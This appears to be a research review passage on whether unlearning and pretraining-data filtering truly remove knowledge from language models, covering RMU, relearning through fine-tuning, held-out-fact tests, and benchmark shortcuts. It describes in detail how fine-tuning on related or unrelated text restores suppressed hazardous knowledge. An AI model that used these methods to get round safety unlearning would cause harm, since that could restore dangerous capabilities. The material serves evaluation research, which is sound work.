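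Across 70 relations and 11 open-weight models, a model could recall a relation well and still fail on the new words. The accuracy with which a linear probe could read the answers at the subject's name predicted success better than recall did. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and success was 0.87 to 0.92, and 0.70 to 0.82 after accounting for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

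Mehri and Schütze call a fact inert if a model can recall it but not reason from it. A birthplace learned from one repeated sentence might well be inert, judging by Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of models trained on a single biography per person. But Mehri and Schütze studied whole relations learned in pretraining, and a single fine-tuned fact may behave differently.

### Answers that need no reasoning

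A two-hop question can easily fail to test reasoning. Asked "In which country was Pärt born?", the filtered model will answer "Estonia" without linking Pärt to Paide and Paide to Estonia, because its training data often describes him as an Estonian composer. The question therefore gives the same result before and after restoration.

The county question is better because Estonia has 15 counties, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time. It can still go wrong if the filter matched only the town's name and left in a statement such as "Pärt comes from Järva County". The model could then name the county directly from pretraining, and fine-tuning on Paide might only increase its confidence in the answer.

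The *Spiegel* question has a different weakness, because the model can learn to go straight from the piece to the town if a training sentence reads "Arvo Pärt, the composer of *Spiegel im Spiegel*, was born in Paide". Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without a chain of thought when both facts of a trio appeared in the same training document. When unrelated facts about ten other trios separated the two, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss was still lower than for random answers. A trainer who only wants the model to give the right county can use the same shortcut by writing "Paide, in Järva County". The model will then answer that question but may still fail on others the trainer didn't anticipate.

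Even careful designs can leave clues to the answer. In another of Balesni and colleagues' examples, the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen comes from Finland, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames. If names matched countries throughout that dataset, the model could have guessed some answers without the new facts. But her surname gives no clue to her favourite programming language, so guessing from names can't explain the overall result.

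Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts by removing any question that a model could still answer with part of it deleted. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the shortened versions were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". This removed 10 to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The screen catches popular answers and direct associations, but it can't detect when a model has memorised the answer to the complete question.

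Memorisation also makes results from larger models hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues put questions from the same collection to 19 models from 2024 and 2025, counting only the questions where the model knew both facts. The gap between direct and step-by-step answers seemed to narrow in larger models, but larger models may have seen more of the answers during pretraining. Balesni and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because a tester can't always stop them from doing so.

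Such models should answer both Pärt questions fairly easily if they recall his birthplace. They may not recall it when a longer task never asks for it directly. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to search its memory when answering reversed questions, but it still did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

A sound test of the restored birthplace would need most of the checks below. The first six apply whether or not the model can use a chain of thought.

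| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Ask both two-hop questions before fine-tuning | The answer leaked through the filter or is easy to guess |
| Keep Järva County and *Spiegel im Spiegel* out of the training sentences | The model learns the two-hop answer directly |
| Ask separately for Paide's county and for the composer of *Spiegel im Spiegel* | The model fails because it doesn't know the older fact |
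| Ask "In which county was the composer born?" and "Which county goes with Arvo Pärt?" | The model answers without using the name or the idea of a birthplace |
| Ask where the composer of *Raua needmine*, a piece by Veljo Tormis, was born | The model now answers "Paide" for any Estonian composer |
| Put the birthplace in the prompt of the original filtered model | The model can't do the reasoning even when it has the fact |
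| For direct answers to the county question, reject any that mention Paide | The model has written out the bridge |

The most convincing check would be to train a second copy of the filtered model on a false birthplace. If the training sentences say that Pärt was born in Haapsalu, the copy should place his birth in Lääne County, where Haapsalu is. No leak or lucky guess would produce that answer, so if the model's answer for the county changes with the town, it must be using the fact it was trained on. Feng and colleagues guarded against leaks and lucky guesses by assigning people to cities at random.

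One question about one fact is still too little evidence. If a model combines a restored fact with older ones 20% of the time, it will fail five independent questions in a row about a third of the time, and a tester could wrongly conclude that it can't combine them at all. With 20 questions, the chance that it fails them all is about 1%. A model is unlikely to know 20 things about a town the size of Paide, so a tester would have to restore several filtered facts and ask a few questions about each.

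## How fine-tuning brings back suppressed knowledge

Suppose a second developer leaves Arvo Pärt's birthplace in the pretraining data and then applies unlearning until the model stops giving it. If someone then fine-tunes this model on the birthplaces of other composers, it may start answering "Paide" again, even though the fine-tuning data doesn't include Pärt's birthplace. The filtered model would not learn his birthplace from the same data.

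### What RMU changes

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model's internal activity, not its answers. It uses a forget set, which is text on the unwanted topic, and a retain set of other text. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe a loss with two parts:

‖h − c·u‖² + α‖h′ − h₀′‖²

Here h is the model's internal vector at a chosen layer while it reads forget text, u is a random vector fixed at the start, and c sets the length of the target. On retain text, h′ is the model's vector at the same layer and h₀′ is the original model's vector. The first part replaces the model's representation of the topic with noise. The second part, weighted by α, keeps everything else as it was.

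This loss doesn't refer to any answer. If the forget set were about Pärt, RMU would scramble the model's representation of text about him without comparing "Paide" with "Tallinn". The loss also depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so the later layers aren't trained and keep whatever facts they stored.

This fits an older view that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior but leaves its underlying knowledge intact. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning made fairly superficial, easily reversed changes to models trained on artificial tasks. Doshi and Stickland similarly describe unlearning as a filter that stops the model from answering. They used RMU to unlearn biology in Llama 3 8B, which cut its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%. When they put five solved jurisprudence questions before each biology question, accuracy rose to 37.6% without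 any change to the weights.

Much of that rise came from the model giving an answer at all, since guessing among four options would score 25%. On the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 42.4%. Fine-tuning provides much stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there.

### A gate shared by many facts

A toy model with invented numbers shows how training on one fact could bring back another. Each fact has a score z = b + g·s, which sets the probability p of the right answer as in the earlier toy model. The trace s is what the weights store about that fact, and g is a gate that many facts share. With b = −7, s = 10 and g = 1, the score is 3 and p is 0.95. Unlearning closes the gate by setting g to 0, which lowers the score to −7 and p to 0.0009 but leaves s at 10.

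Now someone trains the model on one unlearned fact, such as Veljo Tormis's birthplace. The training can change only the gate g, and each step adds 0.02·s·(1 − p) to it.

| Training steps on Tormis | g | p for Tormis | p for Pärt, stored but not trained | p for an absent fact (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
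| 3 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0009 |

Pärt's birthplace comes back exactly as fast as Tormis's, although no training sentence mentioned Pärt. The probability of the absent fact doesn't change, because the model has no trace of it for the open gate to let through. A fact with a weaker trace (s = 6) had a probability of only 0.27 before unlearning and reaches 0.07 after the four steps.

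The toy shows how recovery can work, but not how fast it would be in a real model. Recovery takes four steps here, compared with 16 for learning a fact in the earlier toy, only because of the chosen numbers. While p is small, each step adds about 2 to the score here, compared with about 0.5 there. A real model also has no single number that acts as a gate. However, RMU could plausibly create something similar, because it pushes the representations of all forget text towards the same random vector. Training that undoes the push for one text should therefore partly undo it for others.

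If unlearning blocked each fact separately, training on Tormis would unblock only the fact about him. Pärt's birthplace would stay hidden, even though the model's weights would still hold a trace of it.

### Testing with held-out facts

The shared gate would explain why training on text that lacks a fact can show whether the fact is suppressed or absent. To test for suppression, a tester makes the model unlearn a large set of facts, splits the set at random, trains the model on one part and asks about the other. It must be impossible to guess the held-out answers from the training part. The birthplaces of other composers would be suitable training data for a test on Pärt's birthplace, but "Pärt comes from Järva County" would not, because it narrows down the answer.

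Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed this test from a strict definition of removal, which requires zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had truly lost this fact would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can measure mutual information directly in a large model, but if held-out answers return after training on unrelated facts, the weights must still have contained them.

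They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates, such as the release of *Pac-Man* in 1980 | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, sorted into ten categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with overlapping questions removed | Pretraining |
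| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions each, four for retraining and one held out for testing. For MMLU, each part was a whole category, so a model might be retrained on four categories and tested on a fifth.

Deeb and Roger compared RMU with two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. The random-incorrect-answer method trains it on false versions of each fact. Deeb and Roger used ordinary sentences for unlearning but retrained and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by suppressing one format. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained material.

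They retrained both models in the same way, then measured recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's. This ratio was above 88% for every method on all three sets of pretraining knowledge. It somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing contributes to both scores. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 52.8% and regained about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

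Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, but fine-tuning still recovered the held-out dates.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results differed for the invented birthdays. RMU again hid them without removing them, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery ratio was below 35%. Accuracy must have been even lower, so it was little or no better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. If so, the model's knowledge of the birthdays was itself a superficial change, since it came from fine-tuning.

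They also checked that the birthdays gave no clues to one another. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the others, six points above guessing. Some of that gap may come from reporting the best of several runs.

Another of their experiments supports the view that the two methods had really removed the birthdays. They fine-tuned a model on birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then applied gradient difference with the first half frozen, so the facts had to remain in the weights. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, to make the hiding as specific as possible. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect birthdays hidden one person at a time, at least when half of the network is untouched.

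The finding rests on one dataset, and an earlier version of that dataset gave the opposite result. In that version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning with two methods. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays after unlearning with the same methods.

This suggests that a developer could remove a restored fact more thoroughly than a fact from pretraining. If someone trained Pärt's birthplace into the filtered model, a later round of gradient difference might return the model to roughly its starting point, though RMU probably would not. Facts that O'Neill and colleagues' models forgot in the ordinary way, during later training, usually left a trace. Each birthday was only a link between a name and a year, but a birthplace that the model has learned from varied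 sentences and can reason with may be harder to remove.

Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts, which they have to add by fine-tuning, may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

### Recovery from harmless text

Invented facts can also come back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can recover unlearned information from training on text that doesn't contain it. They used a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made the model unlearn everything about ten of these authors, then tested whether it would again give their full names when given their dates and places of birth.

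One retraining set contained questions about other details of the same authors, such as their genres or awards. The other contained questions about full names in almost the same words, but for different authors. Retraining on the second set brought back far more of the missing names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while retraining on the similarly worded questions recovered names quickly.

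Yoon and colleagues had a comparison model, which most studies of this kind lack. It had been trained on TOFU without the ten authors, so it had never learned their names. It produced none of those names at any point during retraining on either set. The names the unlearned model produced must therefore have come from its own weights.

To explain the effect of wording, they compared the loss on the names with the loss on the stock phrases around them, such as "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the stock phrases. The model had mostly learned to avoid that phrasing, and when retraining made the phrasing likely again, the names also returned. The stock phrases acted much like the gate in the toy model. An unlearned Pärt fact might come back in the same way if the forget set had used "was born in" for every composer.

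The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this, the loss on names and phrases rose about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. Varied sentences have also been found to make a new fact more usable. In both cases, varied wording ties the learning or unlearning more closely to the fact.

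These results limit what can be concluded from the invented birthdays. The TOFU names were also added by fine-tuning, and they returned unless the unlearning was long and varied enough. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove, but some unlearning runs can still leave them in place.

### Whether unrelated text is enough

The evidence conflicts on whether recovery needs related text. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on general web pages and recovered nearly all the lost biology knowledge. Llama 3 8B's score, which had fallen to 13.6% after RMU, returned to 69.5%, almost exactly its original level. Zephyr 7B's score rose from 9.7% to 59.9%, compared with 64.6% originally.

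In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built two methods related to RMU, one that adds a chosen direction to the model's representation of forget text and one that removes a direction from it. Fine-tuning on text from the unlearned domain or a closely related one restored the knowledge, but, contrary to the finding above, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about other subjects did not.

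The difference may be due to the methods, since Dang and colleagues did not run this test on RMU, or to the choice of text. They took their unrelated articles from the same Wikipedia collection as their retain set, and unlearning had already trained the model to treat such text as the original model did. In the toy model, the gate was already open for that text, so training on it would not push the gate further. General web pages are more mixed, and some discuss biology. But the choice of text can't be the whole explanation if, as Doshi and Stickland report, Łucki and colleagues (2024) also reversed unlearning almost completely with unrelated examples.

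Yoon and colleagues got some recovery even from fine-tuning on meaningless text. In a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as passages about Harry when each set of texts got the same number of training steps. The earlier BLUR benchmark paper concluded that closely related text works best, but its related sets were often larger and so got more training. Yoon and colleagues' score measures how much wording an answer shares with the original model's answer. A model that returned to writing normal sentences would score higher without recalling any facts, so the filler result is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than the returning names.

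Unlearning other subjects can also partly restore suppressed knowledge. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to unlearn school biology in a Llama 2 model, which reduced its biology accuracy from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy rose to 41.1% when they then unlearned chemistry, and to 44.7% after physics.

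### Models that only look resistant

An unlearned model may still have the knowledge even if it recovers none of it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how sensitive a model's loss is to each weight, before and after unlearning, on text about the unlearned topic, text about neighbouring subjects and general text. RMU on Llama 3.1 8B changed these sensitivities by 7.1% for the topic, 6.0% for neighbouring subjects and 0.2% for general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% for the topic and 15.3% for general text.

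They then retrained the models and measured how much accuracy on the unlearned topic came back.

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changes mostly on and around the topic | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damage to general text as well | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 |

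RMU regained 27.4 points. Gradient ascent regained far less, but it had damaged the whole model, which also did much worse on general questions and could barely predict ordinary text. The methods in the first row regained nothing because they had removed nothing. A low recovery is therefore evidence of secure removal only if the model first lost the knowledge and still works otherwise. Deeb and Roger's result for the invented birthdays meets both conditions, because they limited the damage to retained material.

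Fine-tuning can also fail to restore knowledge that another method recovers from the same working model. One of Dang and colleagues' models scored 26.5% on biology questions after unlearning and only 29.1% after a brief fine-tuning. When they instead cancelled the single direction in its internal activity that best separated it from the original model, it scored 63.8%, compared with the original's 63.9%. Nearly all the knowledge was still in the model, suppressed largely through that one direction, and the brief fine-tuning had not reversed the suppression. Finding the direction required the original model, so this method is more useful to researchers testing unlearning than to outsiders trying to recover the knowledge.

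### Newer methods that claim resistance

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more detailed account of why suppression is so easy to reverse. A model's internal vectors vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. They found that ordinary unlearning acts mostly along the shared directions, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified mathematical model, they estimate the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction as

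1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the shared directions from the vectors before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes shared directions from the weight updates. They tried this combination with both RMU and MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks until they no longer resemble the originals. They evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test, using held-out questions on computer security.

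| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | After retraining on other facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
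| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row is the best evidence so far that unlearning can withstand this test. The model regained less than six points, and its general knowledge was almost unchanged, so it hadn't collapsed. But MCU alone improved RMU only slightly, and all the good results depend on CIR.

The result doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. The formula implies that enough retraining would also reverse changes along the minor directions, though Xiao and colleagues argue that the necessary training signals would mostly cancel out. Deeb and Roger also point out that their test can miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model. A method that avoids shared directions might come close to this by blocking facts separately instead of all together. Training directly on the missing fact would then be a useful further check,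 since a model should recover a stored fact faster than it learns an absent one.

Wu and colleagues instead insert a projection after some of the layers to delete chosen directions from the internal vectors. They made a model unlearn one topic in school genetics, then retrained it on neighbouring topics. Accuracy on the unlearned topic reached 38.3%, compared with at least 50.6% for the other methods. Retraining on neighbouring topics can teach a model some of the answers, so this test separates recovery from new learning less cleanly than retraining on independent facts does.

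The design has a more basic weakness in an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy could remove the projections. Unlearning trains only these projections, about 100,000 numbers, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. If a developer hid Pärt's birthplace this way, the fact would still be in those weights.

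## Filtered and unlearned models under the same fine-tuning

How fast an unlearned model recovers a subject is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that never learned the subject might pick it up just as fast from the same training. Four research teams have compared the two by giving the same fine-tuning to models pretrained on data with a subject filtered out and to models trained further to suppress it. All four teams removed a whole domain, so none measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a single fact.

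In the fourth study, *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. Their weak filter removed every article that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

| Study | Largest model | Domain | Measure | Result of fine-tuning on the domain |
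|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to biological threats | Accuracy on test questions | Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with a post-training safeguard |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on Wikipedia articles | 13 million tokens undid RMU, 85 million undid weak filtering and 92 million undid strict filtering |
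| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | Undoing RMU took 1.5 times fewer tokens than undoing document filtering, and 13 times fewer than undoing token removal |
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens undid document filtering, and 2.09 million undid filtering combined with suppression during pretraining |

In the last three rows, "undid" means that training lowered the model's loss on text from the domain to that of a model pretrained without a filter. O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy instead.

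Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than unlearning did in the first three studies. *DETER* did not test unlearning without a filter. Filtered models withstood between 100,000 and hundreds of millions of tokens, so the table gives no general figure for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter.

### What unrelated text brings back

O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as their post-training safeguard. Like RMU, it scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, but it does so by pushing that activity to a right angle with its original direction. They applied it to a model that had learned the topic from unfiltered pretraining data.

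They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. The circuit-broken model soon regained its accuracy on the test questions, while the filtered models did not improve.

This applies the test for telling suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge to a whole domain, with a good control. If the Wikipedia text had contained the answers, the filtered models should have learned some of them too, so the circuit-broken model must already have had them in its weights. Dang and colleagues found that training on unrelated text doesn't always restore suppressed knowledge.

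The same difference affects the results of fine-tuning on the domain itself. If the fine-tuning text never states the answer to a test question, a filtered model has to infer it or guess, however long it trains. A model with suppressed knowledge may still recover the answer. The filtered models may therefore have resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning partly because the text left out many of the tested facts or stated them only once or twice.

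### Why the results differ so much

The studies differ most clearly in two models of similar size. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo weak filtering in a model with 254 million parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi needed 120,000 tokens, about 700 times fewer, to undo document filtering in a model with 224 million parameters. Model size can't explain this gap, and the amount of text removed can't either, since Glarou and Jaggi's filter took out 20% of the corpus and should have left their model with less knowledge.

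The most likely explanation is the text used for the comparison. In the Wikipedia study, the unfiltered model had learned biology from Wikipedia articles, and the test measured its loss on more articles of the same kind. The dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered model caught up after training on roughly 62% of that amount, while the RMU model needed about 9%.

Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine mainly from educational web pages, but they measured its loss on research papers from PubMed, a medical database. Fine-tuning on PubMed papers therefore taught the filtered model a writing style that the unfiltered model had rarely seen in training. Learning the usual layout and phrasing of a paper lowers the loss on every page, whether or not the model also learns more medicine.

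A rough calculation supports this. The largest model read about 21 billion tokens in pretraining, so the filter removed the equivalent of about 4 billion. The fine-tuning that undid the filter's effect used 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, which is too short to restate the medical facts in 4 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but it can hardly have learned most of the missing facts.

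Glarou and Jaggi's other measurements support the same conclusion. They continued training well past the point where their models matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, but at the end the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Training evidently restored performance on the papers' text sooner than on questions.

Accuracy has the opposite bias. As in the toy model of training steps, the probability of a right answer can rise a long way before accuracy does. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models may have been learning for some time before their scores improved.

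The studies also use RMU differently. Rathi and Radford used it as an alternative to filtering, as did Shilov and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to an already filtered model, which raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the filter from 0.10 to 0.15 million tokens. That result doesn't contradict the others, because it measures what RMU adds to a filter, not how well RMU works without one.

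The two studies that did use RMU as an alternative still differ. Filtering outlasted RMU by a factor of 6.5 in the Wikipedia study but only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's. Rathi and Radford also tested on PubMed after pretraining on educational web pages. If much of the training goes into learning the style of medical papers, which both kinds of model have to do, the ratio between them shrinks.

Even the same method can give different ratios on the same measure. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing Rathi and Radford's token removal with placeholders took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. In *DETER*, the same method took 2.2 times as many at 1.03 billion parameters. The two teams used different filter settings and model sizes, so neither ratio is likely to hold for another filter.

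In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the models became much better at predicting Spanish.

Filters do not seem harder to undo in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was pretrained on about nine times as much text as their smallest, but undoing document filtering took slightly fewer tokens, 0.10 million compared with 0.13 million. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining, and that this proportion fell more steeply for RMU. The largest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models of 2026.

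### Ignorance before fine-tuning

Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the one that did worst on medical questions before fine-tuning was not the one that resisted fine-tuning longest. The middle column of the table gives the increase in loss on the correct answers to these questions, compared with the unfiltered model, before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Increase in loss on medical answers | Tokens to match the unfiltered model on PubMed |
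|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU left the model with the highest loss but added little resistance to fine-tuning. In Rathi and Radford's study, the RMU model's loss also started very high and fell steeply almost at once. Token removal left their largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors were much larger than the difference in fine-tuning, where token removal took about nine times as many tokens to undo.

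A tester therefore can't conclude from a tiny probability for "Paide" that the fact will take a lot of fine-tuning to restore, because someone may have lowered the probability in a way that a little training reverses.

Suppression during pretraining was the exception. Every 50 pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi inserted one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, then continued ordinary pretraining on the filtered text. Undoing this took 3 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. The method raised loss on general text by only 0.01 in the largest model, though it harmed performance on biology somewhat more.

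These results are promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens. Each result also comes from a single pretraining run, and all use the PubMed measure, on which a change of style may improve the score.

Suppressing a single fact this way can also reveal it. To suppress Pärt's birthplace, the developer would have to train the model to predict sentences containing it less well. The weights would then depend on the fact, which they would not if the developer had only left those sentences out. Suppose a model gives 50 Estonian towns a probability of around 2% each as Pärt's birthplace, but gives Paide one in a million. Anyone who compares the towns can guess which one the developer suppressed. A whole domain is less exposed because thousands of answers would be harder to recover this way, but no one appears to have tested this.

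### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Another way to remove suppressed knowledge is distillation, in which a new model, the student, trains to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. An unlearned teacher still has traces of the knowledge in its weights, but the student starts from different weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. If those outputs no longer reveal the knowledge, the student cannot learn it.

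Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Rathi and Radford say the resulting student model can match one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the students had at most 500 million parameters and were fine-tuned for at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the length of the runs in O'Brien's study.

This fits the explanation that unlearned models recover quickly because of what remains in their weights. The teacher and the student behave much the same before fine-tuning, so a test of their ordinary answers would hardly distinguish them, but the student lacks the trace that remains in the teacher's weights.

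Distillation might work less well for a single fact. A teacher that has unlearned Pärt's birthplace may still give Paide a slightly higher probability than it gives similar towns, or an unusually low one. The student copies the teacher's probabilities, so it could learn either pattern. Distillation is also expensive because the developer has to train another model.

### Learning the test instead of the subject

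O'Brien and colleagues used a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing should score 25%. But always choosing the longest option scored 46%. They also showed three other language models the four options without the question, and these models scored 50 to 55%.

To reduce the problem, the researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a cloze test, which shows the model the question but not the options. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer.

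| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Cloze test, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | about 25% | about 25% |

The strongly filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the 868 harder questions, but almost none of it on the cloze test. Part of what looked like remaining knowledge was therefore probably skill at comparing answer options.

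Filtering also lowered scores on the 405 easy questions, and by more than on the others. Picking the right option without seeing the question must depend partly on familiarity with biology, such as a sense of which phrases sound like a real mechanism.

The cloze test is also a weak measure because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing. That left little knowledge for fine-tuning to restore and little room for the score to rise.

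Fine-tuning can make the problem worse, because a model may pick up hints about the test while learning the subject. In an experiment that shows how this could happen, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers so that the facts were wrong, then added them to the last phase of pretraining. They expected the false information to lower the filtered models' test scores, but it often raised them.

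Text in which every fact is false can't teach true answers, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models enough about the language of biology to choose the likelier option. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting. In another experiment, they altered the models' internal activity directly, which raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. They again suspect that the models had learned a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

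The filtered models might also have scored badly only because the filter had removed multiple-choice examples. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents about general subjects, with the relevant biology removed. On the 868 harder questions, the gap between the two models stayed at about 10 points, with the unfiltered model rising from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%.

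Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the filter's effect. But more practice probably added so little because both models had already been trained on billions of tokens of questions and instructions. A model without that training could gain much more.

A test of restored facts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester tries to restore the birthplaces of ten Estonian composers, all born in small towns, using four-option questions. If the wrong options are always Tallinn, Tartu and Narva, training on five of the questions could teach the model to choose the smallest town. It would then answer the other five correctly without having learned those birthplaces, and the tester could mistake filtered facts for suppressed ones.

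The tester can prevent this by using the other composers' birthplaces as the wrong options, or by asking for the town without options. As a further safeguard, the tester can give the same training to a filtered model that has never seen the facts, because any gain it makes on untrained questions must come from the test or from guessable answers.

### From a missing domain to a missing fact

A filter for a whole domain could withstand 300 million tokens of fine-tuning simply because the domain contains so many facts to restore. Its resistance therefore doesn't show that a filter for one fact would also be hard to undo.

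Suppose a domain has 100,000 facts, and the model learns each one after 40 exposures to a 12-token sentence. Restoring one fact takes 480 tokens, and restoring all of them takes 48 million. Judged by the total, the domain looks extremely resistant, even though each fact takes few tokens to restore.

Ordinary text is also an inefficient way to teach a particular fact. Suppose the fine-tuning text states one fact once every 100,000 tokens and another once every 50 million. Over 300 million tokens, the model sees the first fact 3,000 times and the second 6 times. A model seems to need about 20 to 60 exposures to a fact just to recall it, so it probably still won't know the second one at the end, though forty sentences written about that fact might have been enough.

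New facts can also interfere with one another, as they did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Restoring a domain may therefore take more fine-tuning than the total needed to restore each of its facts separately, which makes it an even poorer guide to how much a single fact needs.

A filter that holds for a domain could still fail quickly for one known fact. The results of the four studies are compatible with this, and the counts from medical codes and invented facts support it.

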